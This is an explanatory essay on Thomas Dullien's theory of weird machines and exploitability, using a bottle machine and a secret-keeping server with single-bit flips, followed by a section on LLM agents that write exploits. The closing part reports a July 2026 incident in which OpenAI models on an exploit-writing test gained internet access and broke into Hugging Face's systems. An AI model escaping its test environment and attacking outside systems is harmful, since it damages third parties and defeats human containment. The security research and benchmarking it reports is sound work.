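# Thomas Dullien's theory of weird machines and its bearing on his views of AI

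## How an exploit becomes a program for an unintended machine

Thomas Dullien, also known as Halvar Flake, is a mathematician and computer scientist who has spent most of his career in computer security. According to his website, he founded zynamics, which made tools for taking apart compiled software, sold it to Google in 2011, and worked from 2016 to 2018 in Project Zero, one of Google's security research teams. In his theory of *weird machines*, he tries to state exactly what attackers do when they exploit a software flaw. Since 2024 he has also published essays on neural networks and on large language models, the text-continuing systems behind today's chatbots.

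Security people usually use "exploit" to mean whatever an attacker sends to a flawed program to get something the program should have withheld. Practitioners bartered exploits for years, and later sold them, without being able to define them much more precisely. In the talk *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, Dullien (2016) collected some of the definitions then in circulation, including "Magic", "I recognize an exploit when I see it" and "When you overwrite EIP" (EIP is the processor register that holds the address of the next instruction). He thought this vagueness did harm. Someone could claim that a flaw was harmless because it amounted to a single wrong bit, and nobody had the terms to prove or refute the claim. Teachers taught a separate trick for each kind of flaw. The people who understood exploits already had the intuitions they needed and gained nothing by writing them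 down.

### From folklore to a definition

Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, first used the phrase "weird machine" in an invited talk in 2009, according to his page *What are Weird Machines?*, and Dullien picked it up from one of Bratus's informal lectures. Dullien gave a first, informal version of the theory in *Exploitation and state machines* (2011), a keynote at the Infiltrate conference in Miami. He asked his audience to follow a program interaction by interaction instead of instruction by instruction, with each interaction moving the program from one valid state to another. Once something corrupts the memory, the number of possible states grows enormously, and the program goes on applying its ordinary operations to states that make no sense. Most of these operations end in a crash. He thought this was not so different from an ordinary processor, on which most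 instructions would also cause a crash at any given moment. He called the ideas folklore, not his own, and wanted them in writing before twenty papers claimed to have invented them.

At the end of that year, *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) took up the talk and added a history. The classic exploits of the 1990s carried their own machine code into the target. Attackers then discovered that they could instead arrange their data so that code already in the target carried out the attack. Bratus and his co-authors called these borrowed operations "weird instructions". One of their examples comes from a memory allocator, the part of a program that hands out blocks of memory and takes them back. This allocator kept its free blocks in a list, and each block recorded the addresses of its neighbours. An attacker who could overwrite those addresses could make the allocator's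 routine upkeep of the list write four bytes of the attacker's choice to a place of the attacker's choice. Bratus and his co-authors regard a working exploit as a constructive proof that the target can perform a computation people had thought impossible.

Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, formalised the notion for untrusted programs that come with a proof of their own safety, and Dullien later borrowed the paper's device of two duelling machines. Rowhammer, a defect in memory chips that lets a program flip bits in cells it never accesses, led him back to a general theory. He had worked with Mark Seaborn on exploiting it in 2015, and the first lesson he drew was that the field needed a proper theory of exploitation. The 2016 talk was his first public attempt at one. He presented the full version in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*,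 which he released as a preprint in 2017 and then published in *IEEE Transactions on Emerging Topics in Computing*. In it he claims the definitions and proofs as his own and credits most of the intuitions to the community of exploit writers. Dullien calls the paper the closest thing he has to a magnum opus.

### The machine the developer meant to build

Dullien argues that one cannot define a flaw in software without considering what a bug-free version would have been. The computer holds only the program that somebody actually wrote, so he treats the bug-free version as a separate object, the *intended finite-state machine*, or intended machine for short. A finite-state machine consists of a set of states and a rule that gives the next state and any output for each state and possible input. Any real software fits this description because real computers have finite memory, although the set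 of states may be enormous and hardly anyone writes it out.

A supermarket machine that accepts empty bottles is a simpler example than Dullien's own, a small server that keeps secrets under passwords. Customers feed in bottles, and the machine keeps a tally, up to a limit of 100. A pay button prints a voucher worth one coin per bottle and resets the tally to zero. A minus button subtracts one from the tally, in case the scanner counts a bottle twice, and should do nothing when the tally is zero. The intended machine has 101 states, one for each tally from 0 to 100, three inputs, and vouchers as its outputs.

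The supermarket has only a general-purpose chip, so a programmer must write code that makes the chip behave like the intended machine. Dullien therefore calls software an *emulator*, and he regards programming in general as building emulators. Suppose the programmer keeps the tally in a single byte, which holds a number from 0 to 255 and wraps around, so that 255 plus one gives 0 and 0 minus one gives 255. For each bottle, the code refuses it if the tally is 100 and otherwise adds one. For the minus button, the code subtracts one, but the programmer forgot to make it check first whether the tally is zero.

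The specification of an intended machine also includes *security properties*. These are statements about sequences of states, inputs and outputs that are true of the intended machine and that an attacker tries to make false on the real device. The bottle machine needs only one security property, which is that its vouchers never add up to more than the number of bottles fed in. Many malfunctions don't violate this property. For example, a voucher that is one coin short is a nuisance to the customer but does not breach security in this sense.

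Since the intended machine is free of bugs by definition, mistakes in the design fall outside the theory. If a customer can pull a bottle back out on a string and feed it in again, the software has still emulated the intended machine faithfully. In the abstract of a talk also called *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability*, Dullien (2018) says that his approach concentrates on memory corruption and extends to many other programming mistakes, but does not address side channels (such as timing leaks), weak protocols or problems that are present by design. He also concedes that developers often work from a specification that is highly incomplete or does not exist. Two engineers who disagree about what the software was supposed to do may then disagree about whether it has gone wrong, and they cannot use the definitions to settle the dispute.

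### Sane, transitory and weird states

A state of the computer consists of the contents of every memory cell, the program, and the line of the program that the processor will execute next. Q_θ is the set of states of the intended machine, and Q_cpu is the set of states of the computer. Dullien connects the two sets with two mappings. *Instantiation*, γ, maps each intended state to the set of all computer states that can represent it. That set is usually large, because a tally of 3 remains a tally of 3 whatever the scanner has left elsewhere in memory. *Abstraction*, α, maps a computer state to the intended state it represents. It is a partial mapping, undefined for many computer states. The states for which it is defined are the *sane states*.

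A state without an intended counterpart can be harmless. When a bottle arrives and the tally is 3, the chip copies the 3 into a register, adds one, and writes 4 back to memory. Between the addition and the writing, the computer is in a state that represents neither tally. Dullien calls such a state *transitory* if it lies between two sane states connected by a transition of the intended machine, and if the computer always reaches the second state before producing any output, whatever further input arrives. An attacker can't change that outcome, so transitory states don't affect security.

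All the other states are *weird states*, and the computer's states therefore divide without overlap:

Q_cpu = Q_sane ∪ Q_trans ∪ Q_weird

While the bottle machine's chip waits for a customer, any tally from 101 to 255 is weird, meaning it corresponds to nothing in the intended machine. These tallies make up 155 of the byte's 256 possible values.

A computer can enter a weird state in several ways. Dullien thinks human error is probably the most common cause in practice. The forgotten check is an example, since pressing the minus button at zero makes the tally 255. Hardware can also fail while the code is flawless, as when the top bit of the byte flips and a tally of 3 becomes 131. Damage in storage or transmission can alter the program itself, so that the limit of 100 becomes 228 and the 101st bottle goes through. Xu (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a course at the University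 of Waterloo, places such failures along the path from specification to source code to machine code to execution, and attributes them to the developer, the compiler or the hardware according to the step that breaks. Dullien does not list the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, but he did not intend his list to be complete, and the definition of a weird state does not depend on the cause.

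### Input as a program

A program usually cannot detect that the computer has entered a weird state, so it keeps running. It applies operations written for sane states to a weird one, and the result is usually another weird state. To see how an attacker can use this, Dullien asks readers to view sending input to a machine as the same thing as programming it, a change of perspective he calls crucial.

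Each input selects an operation, and the operation changes the contents of memory. The sequence "bottle, bottle, pay" is therefore a list of instructions in a language of three words, and the chip's code fixes what each word does. The developer, who controls the code and the memory, takes the usual view that those are the program and the input is data. The attacker, who controls the input, regards it as the program and the contents of memory as the data. Dullien holds that there is no mathematical distinction between the two perspectives. While the computer stays among sane states, the attacker's view is correct but has no consequence, because a program in this language can only take the intended machine through moves that its designer allowed.

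In a weird state, the same three words are available, but their effects change. At a tally of 255, the minus button still subtracts one and leaves 254, but a bottle wipes out the tally, because 255 plus one gives 0. The pay button prints a voucher for 255 coins. When the emulated transitions of the intended machine operate on weird states, they give rise to a computing device that Dullien calls the *weird machine*.

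Dullien formally defines a weird machine in seven parts, like any finite-state machine with outputs. Its states are the weird states, and it starts in the one that the attacker manages to enter. It stops at any sane or transitory state, because from there the program is emulating the intended machine again. The other parts are the inputs it accepts, the outputs it can produce, a rule for the next state and a rule for the output. Its inputs and outputs need not match those of the intended machine. For example, the intended bottle machine cannot output a voucher for 255 coins.

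The weird machine of a bottle counter could be tabulated in an afternoon, but that of real software is much harder to describe. It takes inputs as instructions, as the intended machine does. The intended machine can reach only a well-defined set of safe states, but nobody knows in advance how many states the weird machine has or how they are connected, because both depend on the emulator and on the exact weird state at the start. Nobody knows in advance how much the weird machine can compute, either. Dullien's intuition is that more complex software yields a more powerful weird machine, because the software's own operations become the instructions, but he adds that how the programmer implemented those operations is just as important. Nobody designed the instruction set. Each instruction has a definite effect, but many are extremely unwieldy, and the attacker has to work out the effects while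 building the attack.

Other writers now use the term more broadly. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM* on weird machines that arise from the performance optimisations of modern processors, treats the programmer's error as only one of many ways to reach behaviour that the target's own mechanisms make possible. It agrees with Dullien about where the instructions come from, but it gives much less weight to the initial mistake and extends the idea to side channels, which his approach leaves out.

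### Setup, instantiation, programming

Dullien defines exploitation as a process of setup, instantiation and programming, given a way to enter a weird state from certain sane states. During setup, the attacker steers the software into one of those sane states. During instantiation, the attacker moves it into the weird state. The attacker then programs the weird machine so that the computer violates a security property of the intended machine, and an exploit is "just" a program that does this.

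To attack the bottle machine, an attacker makes sure that the tally is zero, presses minus, then presses pay. The setup matters because at a tally of 3 the same two presses produce a legitimate voucher for two coins. In serious attacks, setup can be much of the work. Dullien explained in 2011 that attackers spend a lot of time arranging the initial state so that they can control the later transitions, and that some risk of failure remains because they cannot know that state completely.

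A single flaw usually allows many exploits, and Dullien thinks the number is probably infinite. A thief who worries that a voucher for 255 coins would attract attention can press minus 156 times from zero, which brings the tally to 100. The computer is then back in a sane state and the weird machine has stopped. But the voucher for 100 coins still breaks the security property, because nobody has fed in a bottle. The property concerns the whole sequence of inputs and outputs, so returning to a sane state does not by itself undo an attack.

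On this definition, an exploit does not have to overwrite EIP. Overwriting it is convenient because it lets the attacker leave the weird machine and run ordinary code on the processor, whose instructions are well understood, but the bottle thief does not need to do this. Dullien also rejects a test favoured in some academic papers, which was to show that an attack technique is Turing-complete, meaning that it could carry out any computation given enough memory. He calls this a misuse of the term and points out that it is trivial to specify an intended machine that offers such computation to its users as a feature, without violating any security property. Showing that a technique is powerful therefore requires demonstrating a security violation.

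## One program written two ways, and what a single flipped bit does to each

The bottle machine fails because its programmer forgot a check. In Dullien's own example, the fault comes from outside the program, when a single bit of memory flips. He wrote the same program twice, storing its data differently each time, and asked whether the flip helps an attacker more in one version than in the other.

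The program is a server that stores secrets. Each input is a pair of 32-bit numbers, a password and a secret. If the password is new, the server stores the pair, up to a limit of 5,000 pairs. If the password is already stored, the server ignores the second number, prints the secret stored under that password and deletes the pair. It prints 0 if either number is zero, or if a new pair arrives when the memory is full. The server cannot distinguish a wrong guess from a new deposit, so it stores wrong guesses too.

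### The security game

Informally, nobody should get a stored secret without knowing or guessing its password. To make this exact, Dullien borrows a device from cryptography, a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker writes one or more attacking programs and fixes the probability of using each. An attacking program reads the server's outputs and chooses the next input.
2. The defender draws a password and a secret at random from all the 32-bit numbers.
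3. The attacker draws one of the programs and lets it send n_setup inputs to the server.
4. The defender sends the password and the secret to the server.
5. The attacker's program sends another n_exploit inputs.

The attacker wins if the defender's secret, s, appears anywhere in the server's outputs. The security property sets a ceiling on the chance of this:

P[s ∈ outputs] ≤ (n_setup + n_exploit) / 2^32

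Every input counts as an attempt, including those the attacker sends before the defender has stored anything. A million attempts give a chance of success of at most 1,000,000 / 4,294,967,296, or about one in 4,300. A cleverer attacking program should not be able to exceed this limit.

### What the attacker may damage

Both versions run on a toy computer with eight simple operations and 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each. The lowest cells serve as registers, the scratch space a processor uses for arithmetic. The computer keeps the program separate from the data, so a flipped bit can change the server's data but not its instructions.

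Cryptographers state exactly what an attacker can do before they call a cipher secure, and Dullien wants the same for memory corruption. He sketches three attacker models. The strongest can stop the program at any point, flip one chosen bit anywhere and let the program continue. The second can do the same but cannot touch cells 0 to 6, the registers. The third can flip a chosen bit only at one fixed point in the program, which is closer to what a real bug allows. Dullien says he chose the second model for convenience, and he adds the flip to step 5 of the game. His 2016 talk used a weaker attacker, who could flip the bit only while the server was waiting for input.

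In a master's thesis, Bossen, Olesen and Joensen (2017) broke the security of three widely used programs, OpenSSH (which handles remote logins), su and vsftpd, by flipping just one chosen bit in each.

### The linked list

The faster version stores each password and its secret in a record of three cells. The third cell holds a pointer (the address of another record). One chain of pointers links the records in use, and a second chain links the free ones. To find a password, the server follows the first chain. To release a record, it writes the address of the first free record into the released record's pointer cell and makes the released record the new head of the free chain.

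Dullien proves this version exploitable by giving an exploit, which he draws as a series of memory diagrams. If we number the cells from the first one after the registers, the records start at cells 0, 3, 6, 9 and so on. The attacker stores three pairs, which fill the first three records, and the defender's pair goes into the record at 9. The attacker then retrieves the third pair, then the second, and stores two new pairs. The server reuses the most recently released record first, so the first new pair (A) lands at 3 and the second (B) at 6. So far the attacker has only used the server as its designer intended, and the memory is in a sane state.

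In the diagrams, A's pointer, in cell 5, now holds 6, the address of B. The attacker flips its lowest bit and turns the 6 into a 7. Xu, who retells the attack in six steps, identifies the same bit. From now on, a search that passes through A reads the next record one cell out of alignment:

| Cell | Content | Role if the record starts at 6 | Role if the record starts at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | B's password | password | none |
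| 7 | B's secret | secret | password |
| 8 | B's pointer | pointer | secret |
| 9 | defender's password | start of the next record | pointer |

The attacker sends B's secret as if it were a password. The server finds it in cell 7, where it now looks for a password, and prints the contents of cell 8, which are useless. To release the record, the server then writes the address of the first free record, 12, into cell 9, which it now treats as the pointer cell. This overwrites the defender's random password with a number the attacker can work out by counting records. The attacker sends 12 as a password and receives the defender's secret.

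The attack takes nine inputs. With that many, its chance of success should be at most about two in a billion, but it succeeds almost every time. The last two inputs are the weird machine's program, and the processor runs them without leaving the paths that the server's code allows.

The diagrams do not quite match the code. They require A's record to point to B's, although the server stored B later. That would happen if new records joined the chain at its tail, but they join at the head in both the printed listing and Dullien's 2016 slides. A's record would therefore point to the defender's, and the attack as drawn would fail. It works with a different setup. Before the defender arrives, the attacker stores three pairs, retrieves the second and stores a new pair in its place. The new record, at 3, joins at the head and points to the third pair, at 6. The defender's pair then goes into the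 record at 9. The attacker flips the same bit, sends the third pair's secret and then sends 12. The release damages the chain further along, but the defender's record is now at the head, so the server finds that record before reaching the damage. This version needs seven inputs from the attacker.

The printed listing has worse problems and could not run at all. The loop that builds the free chain starts at cell 5 when it should start at cell 7, and because it advances in steps of three it jumps over the value at which it should stop. The search for a password starts at the cell containing the address of the first record without following that address. On release, the code writes the constant 5 where it should write the address of the first free record, and it never takes the released record out of the chain in use. None of this rescues the design, because the repaired attack works against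 the linked list as the slides describe it. (With the listing's own addresses, where the first record starts at cell 7, the attacker has to move everything along by one record, because flipping the lowest bit adds one only to an even number.)

### The flat array

The slower version has 5,000 slots of two cells each, one for a password and one for its secret. The server scans the slots from the beginning to find a password, and stores a new pair in the first slot whose password is zero. No cell in the array contains the address of another cell. The server keeps its addresses in the registers, where this attacker cannot reach them, so a flipped bit can change a value but cannot send the server to the wrong address. In the 2016 talk, Dullien already suspected that programs were so hard to protect because of indirection, in which one cell refers to another.

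To prove that something is unexploitable, one has to cover every possible attack. Dullien does this by emulation. He lists everything the flip can do to the array and argues that an attacker without the flip can achieve the same, or something at least as good, by sending more inputs. His list has five entries:

| What the flip changes | State afterwards | How an attacker without the flip keeps up |
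|---|---|---|
| One bit of a stored password | sane | Retrieve the secret and store it under the altered password |
| One bit of a stored password, which then equals another stored password | weird | Keep one of the two secrets under a password that nobody uses |
| One bit of a stored secret | sane | Retrieve the secret and store the altered one under the same password |
| The only 1 in a stored secret, which leaves zero | weird | Send two zeros, which makes the server print the same 0 |
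| The only 1 in a stored password, which leaves zero | sane | Retrieve the pair, which empties the slot |

The first and third methods require the attacker to know the password. The flip doesn't help an attacker who doesn't know it, because an unknown random number with one bit changed is still an unknown random number, and the attacker still has to guess the password to get a changed secret.

The second entry takes the most work. The intended machine never holds two pairs with the same password, so the state is weird. The first query for that password returns whichever secret comes first in the array and puts the real server back in a sane state. The attacker without the flip imitates this by storing one of the pairs under a spare password and choosing which of the two to query. A spare password must exist, because an attack that used them all would need 2^32 − 1 inputs, and the ceiling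 for that many is almost 1 anyway.

The order of the slots can therefore matter. An attacker who wants to put an altered pair back into a particular slot must first fill every earlier empty slot. That takes up to 4,999 inputs to store dummy pairs and another 4,999 to remove them, for a total of 9,998 extra inputs, which Dullien rounds up to 10,000.

Three of the five entries lead from one sane state to another along a path that the intended machine does not have. In *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019) point out that such a move involves no weird state and so would not count as an exploit under Dullien's definition, although the program is plainly misbehaving. They instead define an exploit as an attack on the compiled program that produces behaviour nothing in the source language could have produced. Their objection applies to Dullien's definition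 but not to his proof, which also covers the sane-to-sane moves.

### Checking the proof

The emulation leads to a proof by contradiction. Let N be the number of inputs that the attacker sends. Dullien supposes that some attacker with the flip wins with a probability above N/2^31. This is twice the ceiling, the advantage of someone who knows one bit in advance. An attacker without the flip can then win with at least the same probability by sending at most N + 10,000 inputs. Dullien assumes, without proving it, that the flat-array program respects its ceiling as long as nobody corrupts the memory. For N + 10,000 inputs that ceiling is (N + 10,000)/2^32. The two statements contradict each other if

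N / 2^31 ≥ (N + 10,000) / 2^32

and this holds only when N is at least 10,000.

Dullien claims the contradiction for every N. In his last line he credits the attacker without the flip with a probability above (N + 10,000)/2^31, which does not follow from his supposition. He then compares it with N/2^32, the ceiling for an attacker who has sent only N inputs. For attackers who make fewer than 10,000 attempts, the argument supports a weaker bound:

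P[s ∈ outputs] ≤ (N + 10,000) / 2^32

With nine inputs, the number that broke the linked list in the diagrams, the corrected bound is about one in 430,000 instead of two in a billion. The chance stays below five in a million for anyone with fewer than 10,000 attempts, and with a million attempts the correction hardly changes the result. The weaker bound probably still overstates the danger, since most of the extra inputs only move pairs around. The flat array is still far safer than the linked list, but Dullien has not shown that a short attack gains less than one bit.

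The list of five flips has a second gap. Dullien does not prove that the list is complete, but says that readers can easily verify it by inspecting the code. The list covers only slots in use. In the 2016 talk, Dullien had dealt with flips in empty slots, assuming that an empty slot contains two zeros. A flip in the password cell then creates a pair whose secret is 0, and the server can at worst print that 0. A flip in the secret cell has no effect, because the server still treats the slot as empty and overwrites it.

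In the preprint's listing, however, a released slot still contains its secret, because the code prints the secret but sets only the password to zero. If an attacker flips the lowest bit of that slot's password cell, the password becomes 1. The attacker can then send 1 and receive a secret that the server should have erased. This transition is missing from the list of five.

Leaving a retrieved secret in its slot does no harm in the game as stated. The defender never retrieves the secret it stores, so that secret can be left behind only after the attacker has sent the right password and already won. All the other leftover secrets are the attacker's own. But people who use such a server do retrieve their secrets. If the game let the defender do so before the attacker's final turn, the attacker could flip one bit in the vacated slot and read the secret almost every time, provided no new pair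 had overwritten it. One more instruction, writing a zero over the secret after reading it, would prevent this. It would also make the code match Dullien's description, in which the server releases a pair of cells by zeroing them.

### What "provable" covers

With the flat array, two of the five flips put the computer into a weird state, so a weird machine exists, and the attacker can send it inputs. Dullien proved that no program for this machine gives the attacker a useful advantage in obtaining the defender's secret. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) credits him with a different argument, that given certain constraints, one can prove the absence of some kinds of weird machine.

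In the 2016 talk, Dullien distinguished non-exploitability from correctness. Software is provably correct if no sequence of inputs can lead it into a weird state. It is non-exploitable if every weird state that a given attacker can reach leads back to a harmless sane state. A correct program can still be exploitable once a memory chip fails, as a properly coded linked list would be.

Whether a program is secure depends on which attacker is assumed. In the strongest of Dullien's three attacker models, the attacker can also flip bits in registers, and a single flip then defeats the flat-array version too. The attacker stores two pairs, and the defender's pair goes into the third slot. The attacker then asks for the second pair. Just before the server reads that pair's secret, a register holds the secret's address, which is 9 in the listing. Flipping one bit changes the 9 to 11, the address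 of the defender's secret, and the server prints that instead. The attack takes three inputs. Real processors rarely corrupt their registers, but programs routinely save register contents to ordinary memory, where a bit flip could change them.

The argument about duplicated passwords also relies on the attacker having only one flip. Later work on hardware faults frames its problems in much the same way. *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks* (2025), for example, defines its threat model by a program, a property that holds in every fault-free run, and a "fault budget" that limits the number of faults per run. In those terms, Dullien's result concerns a 45-line program, a budget of one flip outside the registers, and one property, the secrecy of a single pair that its owner never retrieves. He presents it as a first step and leaves open which other data structures can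 resist corruption and how much slower they would be.

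## What the theory predicts about defences and automated exploit writing

Dullien could prove a 45-line program unexploitable because he could list everything that one flipped bit might do to it, but nobody can write such a list for a browser or an operating system. At the end of his paper, he uses his definitions to work out how far to trust an expert who calls a flaw in software of that size harmless, and which defences are worth building for it. Later experiments bear on several of these claims.

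### Calling a flaw harmless

One exploit is enough to show that a flaw is exploitable, but showing that it isn't requires ruling out every program for a weird machine whose instructions nobody has documented. Dullien compares a vulnerability to an assembly language for a computer that nobody designed for programming and nobody has programmed before. Attackers can often start the weird machine in many different states, so anyone arguing that a flaw is harmless has to account for each starting state and everything that can follow from it.

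Dullien says that even experts routinely misjudge whether attackers can exploit a flaw, and gives three cases: a flaw in the mail server Sendmail, one in the Apache web server that passed a negative length to a routine that copies memory, and Rowhammer, which causes random bit flips. In each case, much of the security and computer science community was convinced that attackers could do nothing useful with the corrupted memory, until someone proved them wrong. But Dullien picked these cases himself and doesn't count the flaws that experts dismissed correctly, so the cases show that experts make this mistake but not how often.

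### Blocking a technique or stopping the program

A mitigation is a defence that leaves the bug in place and tries to make it harder to exploit. Many mitigations block one technique. Dullien likens this to banning one idiom in a programming language, because programmers will find another way to say the same thing unless the idiom is unavoidable. Finding a new technique takes the attacker some work, but perhaps only once, because it will also work in later attacks on the same target.

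He has similar doubts about defences that rely on randomness. The best known is address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which puts a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses. Someone who repeatedly attacks the same target is programming a closely related weird machine each time, and Dullien suspects that at least one of these machines allows a program that works even if the attacker doesn't know the exact state. He also suspects that randomisation beyond ASLR adds little unless something stops the attacker from reading crucial parts of memory.

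When it announced its HARDEN programme, DARPA (2021), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, warned that an exploit for one system can give a big hint about how to attack others with similar mechanisms, even if different vendors built them independently.

Dullien prefers mitigations that detect corruption, or a large class of weird states, and quickly stop the program, however the attacker programs the weird machine. His example is a strong stack cookie, a secret value that sits in front of a function's return address. The program checks this value before the function returns and stops if an overflow has changed it. The equivalent on the bottle machine would be to check the tally before every operation and halt if it exceeds 100. This would catch all 155 weird tallies, whether a forgotten check or a flipped bit had caused them.

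Control-flow integrity (CFI) restricts a program to the paths between instructions that its code allows. Dullien argues that even perfect CFI does not guarantee security. Both versions of his secret-keeping server had perfect CFI, because his toy computer gave the attacker no way to divert the program, but the attacker could still extract the secret from the linked-list version. By his account, the only thing perfect CFI obviously prevents is arbitrary system calls (requests to the operating system) outside the program's normal sequence.

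Dullien says that people who knew the theory would have been less surprised by counterfeit object-oriented programming and data-oriented programming, two kinds of attack that CFI stops only partly or not at all. Researchers had published both by 2016, before his preprint, so the theory explains them after the fact, and the experiments of 2026 are a fairer test of it.

### Weird states or insecure compilation

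A defence that looks for weird states can only catch attacks that pass through one, so the objection of Paykin and colleagues matters in practice. If the second-highest bit of the bottle machine's tally flips, 3 becomes 67, which is still a sane tally. The thief can then print a voucher for 67 coins after feeding in three bottles. This breaks the security property without producing a weird state, so the theft is not an exploit under Dullien's definition, and the check for tallies above 100 would not detect it.

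Paykin and colleagues compare the compiled program with its own source code instead of with an intended machine. They call the vulnerable part of the source program V and its compiled form V↓. The attacker, A, is whatever surrounds V↓ and interacts with it. Writing B for behaviour, they count A as an exploit if

there is no source-language context C such that B(C[V]) corresponds to B(A[V↓])

The source program could never have behaved that way. They prove that a compiler admits no exploits exactly when it preserves every property that a source component keeps no matter what source-language code surrounds it.

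On this definition, the jump from 3 to 67 is an exploit, as long as the record of behaviour includes the bottles. The definition also covers an attack that Dullien's approach leaves out, in which someone finds a password one character at a time by timing the program's answers. The source code is also written down, so engineers who disagree about what the software was meant to do can at least consult it and the rules of the language.

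The drawback is that the source code may itself be wrong. Suppose the programmer who forgot the check wrote the bottle counter in C and kept the tally in an unsigned byte. In C, subtracting one from zero and storing the result in an unsigned byte gives 255, so the source program prints the same fraudulent voucher as the compiled one. The theft is therefore not an exploit under Paykin and colleagues' definition, but it is under Dullien's. They accept such results, and give the example of a program that stores its users' passwords unencrypted, which counts as unexploitable in their framework. Dullien's definition is better for programmers' mistakes, and theirs is better for faults in the layers beneath a correct source program.

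Their other complaint is weaker. Some C programs rely harmlessly on operations whose results the language doesn't define, and Paykin and colleagues say the earlier theory counts these as exploits. Such an operation may well put the computer into a weird state, but for Dullien an exploit must also violate a security property.

The two definitions also differ in how they treat halting a program. Paykin and colleagues consider a source program that always outputs a non-negative number, and an attacker who introduces a negative number into the compiled version. A check that prints 0 instead removes the exploit, but one that suppresses the output does not, because the source program always outputs a number. By that standard, halting on a weird state is itself a deviation. Under Dullien's definition, a halt is a security failure only if the specification includes availability among the security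 properties.

Either definition could guide a tool that looks for weird machines in code. The security firm Trail of Bits proposed one in 2018 in *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird*, which gives the example of a short function that links one list item to another. The programmer assumes that the function will receive only list items, but the compiled code accepts any address. The firm calls this a "loose contract" and suggests describing each piece of code by the conditions it needs before it runs and those it guarantees afterwards. A tool could then find fragments that accept too much, work out their side effects and add checks that stop the program. The firm required such fragments to be Turing-complete, the test that Dullien rejects. It said that the tools did not exist yet and hoped that DARPA would fund them.

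DARPA funded work of this kind. Under one programme, the company Galois, where Paykin and her co-authors worked, set out to build tools based on their framework. Galois' *Synthesizing Evidence of Emergent Computation (SEEC)* says the aim was to analyse a system's design and generate concrete examples of the unintended computations it allows. Another DARPA programme, HARDEN, has a similar purpose. DARPA's *Hardening Development Toolchains Against Emergent Execution Engines* adds that chains of exploit steps are, counterintuitively, robust and portable between different vendors' products.

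### Agents that learn the machine by trying it

Those projects analyse code or designs to find out what a weird machine can do. Exploit writers usually find out by experiment while they build the attack. This suggests that a program could write exploits by repeatedly sending an input, observing the result and revising the attempt. Dullien does not draw this inference or discuss automation in the paper.

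Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Dullien thanks in the paper, tried something very close to it. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes how he built agents on two large language models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and gave them a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. Another of his agents had found the flaw, so no exploit for it was public. He set six scenarios with different mitigations, restrictions and goals. In some, the agent could not assume anything about the initial layout of memory.

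The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A run of that length cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. Most challenges took less than an hour.

In the hardest task, GPT-5.2 had to write a given text to a file. Heelan had removed the interpreter's functions for accessing the file system and switched on ASLR, fine-grained CFI, a hardware-protected record of return addresses and a sandbox, among other defences. The agent succeeded by chaining seven function calls. The successful run used 50 million tokens, took just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including Heelan's parallel runs.

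The agents first turned the flaw into a set of operations for reading and changing the interpreter's memory, which they worked out by reading source code, debugging, and trial and error. In Dullien's terms, they discovered the instruction set and then programmed in it, although Heelan does not mention weird machines. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in explaining that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, worried Anthropic because it could both turn vulnerabilities into basic operations and combine those operations into complete attacks.

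Heelan expects exploit writing to become "industrialised", meaning that an organisation's output will depend on how many tokens it can use rather than how many hackers it employs. For this to happen, he says, an agent must be able to search the space of solutions without human help, using suitable tools and a model good enough to make sensible decisions. It must also have a fast, accurate and automatic way to verify a solution.

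Exploits meet the second condition unusually well, partly because, under Dullien's definition, an exploit makes the target do something that the intended machine never does. A tester only has to watch for that event. In some of Heelan's scenarios, the test was whether a network connection arrived, because the interpreter can't open one in normal operation.

Heelan cautions that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. He also notes that the agents used known flaws in the mitigations and gaps in how people deploy them, as human exploit writers usually do, and did not find a new, general way to break any of them.

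He also doubts that his results carry over to tasks in which the agent cannot search offline. Inside a company's network, one wrong step can expose the intruder and end the search for good. The Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity* describes a later, unplanned case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models taking an exploit-writing test gained unrestricted internet access and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Agents can evidently do some of this work in a live environment, but one incident is weak evidence of how reliably they can do it.

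### Do mitigations still hold?

Drawing on the progress of early 2026, the software-security researcher Mathias Payer argues in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (2026) that agents "render tedious mitigations useless", because an agent can keep improving an exploit by itself until it has turned a crash into a complete attack. He expects exploits to become a cheap commodity and thinks that agents currently favour attackers. This complements Dullien's argument that an attacker may have to develop a workaround only once, since Payer says that even the first workaround now takes little effort.

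Payer gives no measurements, but a large benchmark followed within weeks. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, collected 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in V8 (the JavaScript engine of Chrome) and in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent received an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to turn it into an attack that ran unauthorised code. The main runs had mitigations and the model providers' safety filters switched off. The researchers then repeated the tasks that each model had solved, this time with standard mitigations on. The successes before and after, for the three best models, were:

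| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The mitigations stopped about 70% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 80% of GPT-5.5's, so calling the defences "useless" was too strong in May 2026, at least against attackers limited to two hours. In *ExploitBench* (2026), which tests only V8 with its defences in place, publicly available models also stalled at the early stages of an attack, while an unreleased model used 18 of 41 bugs to run code of its choice.

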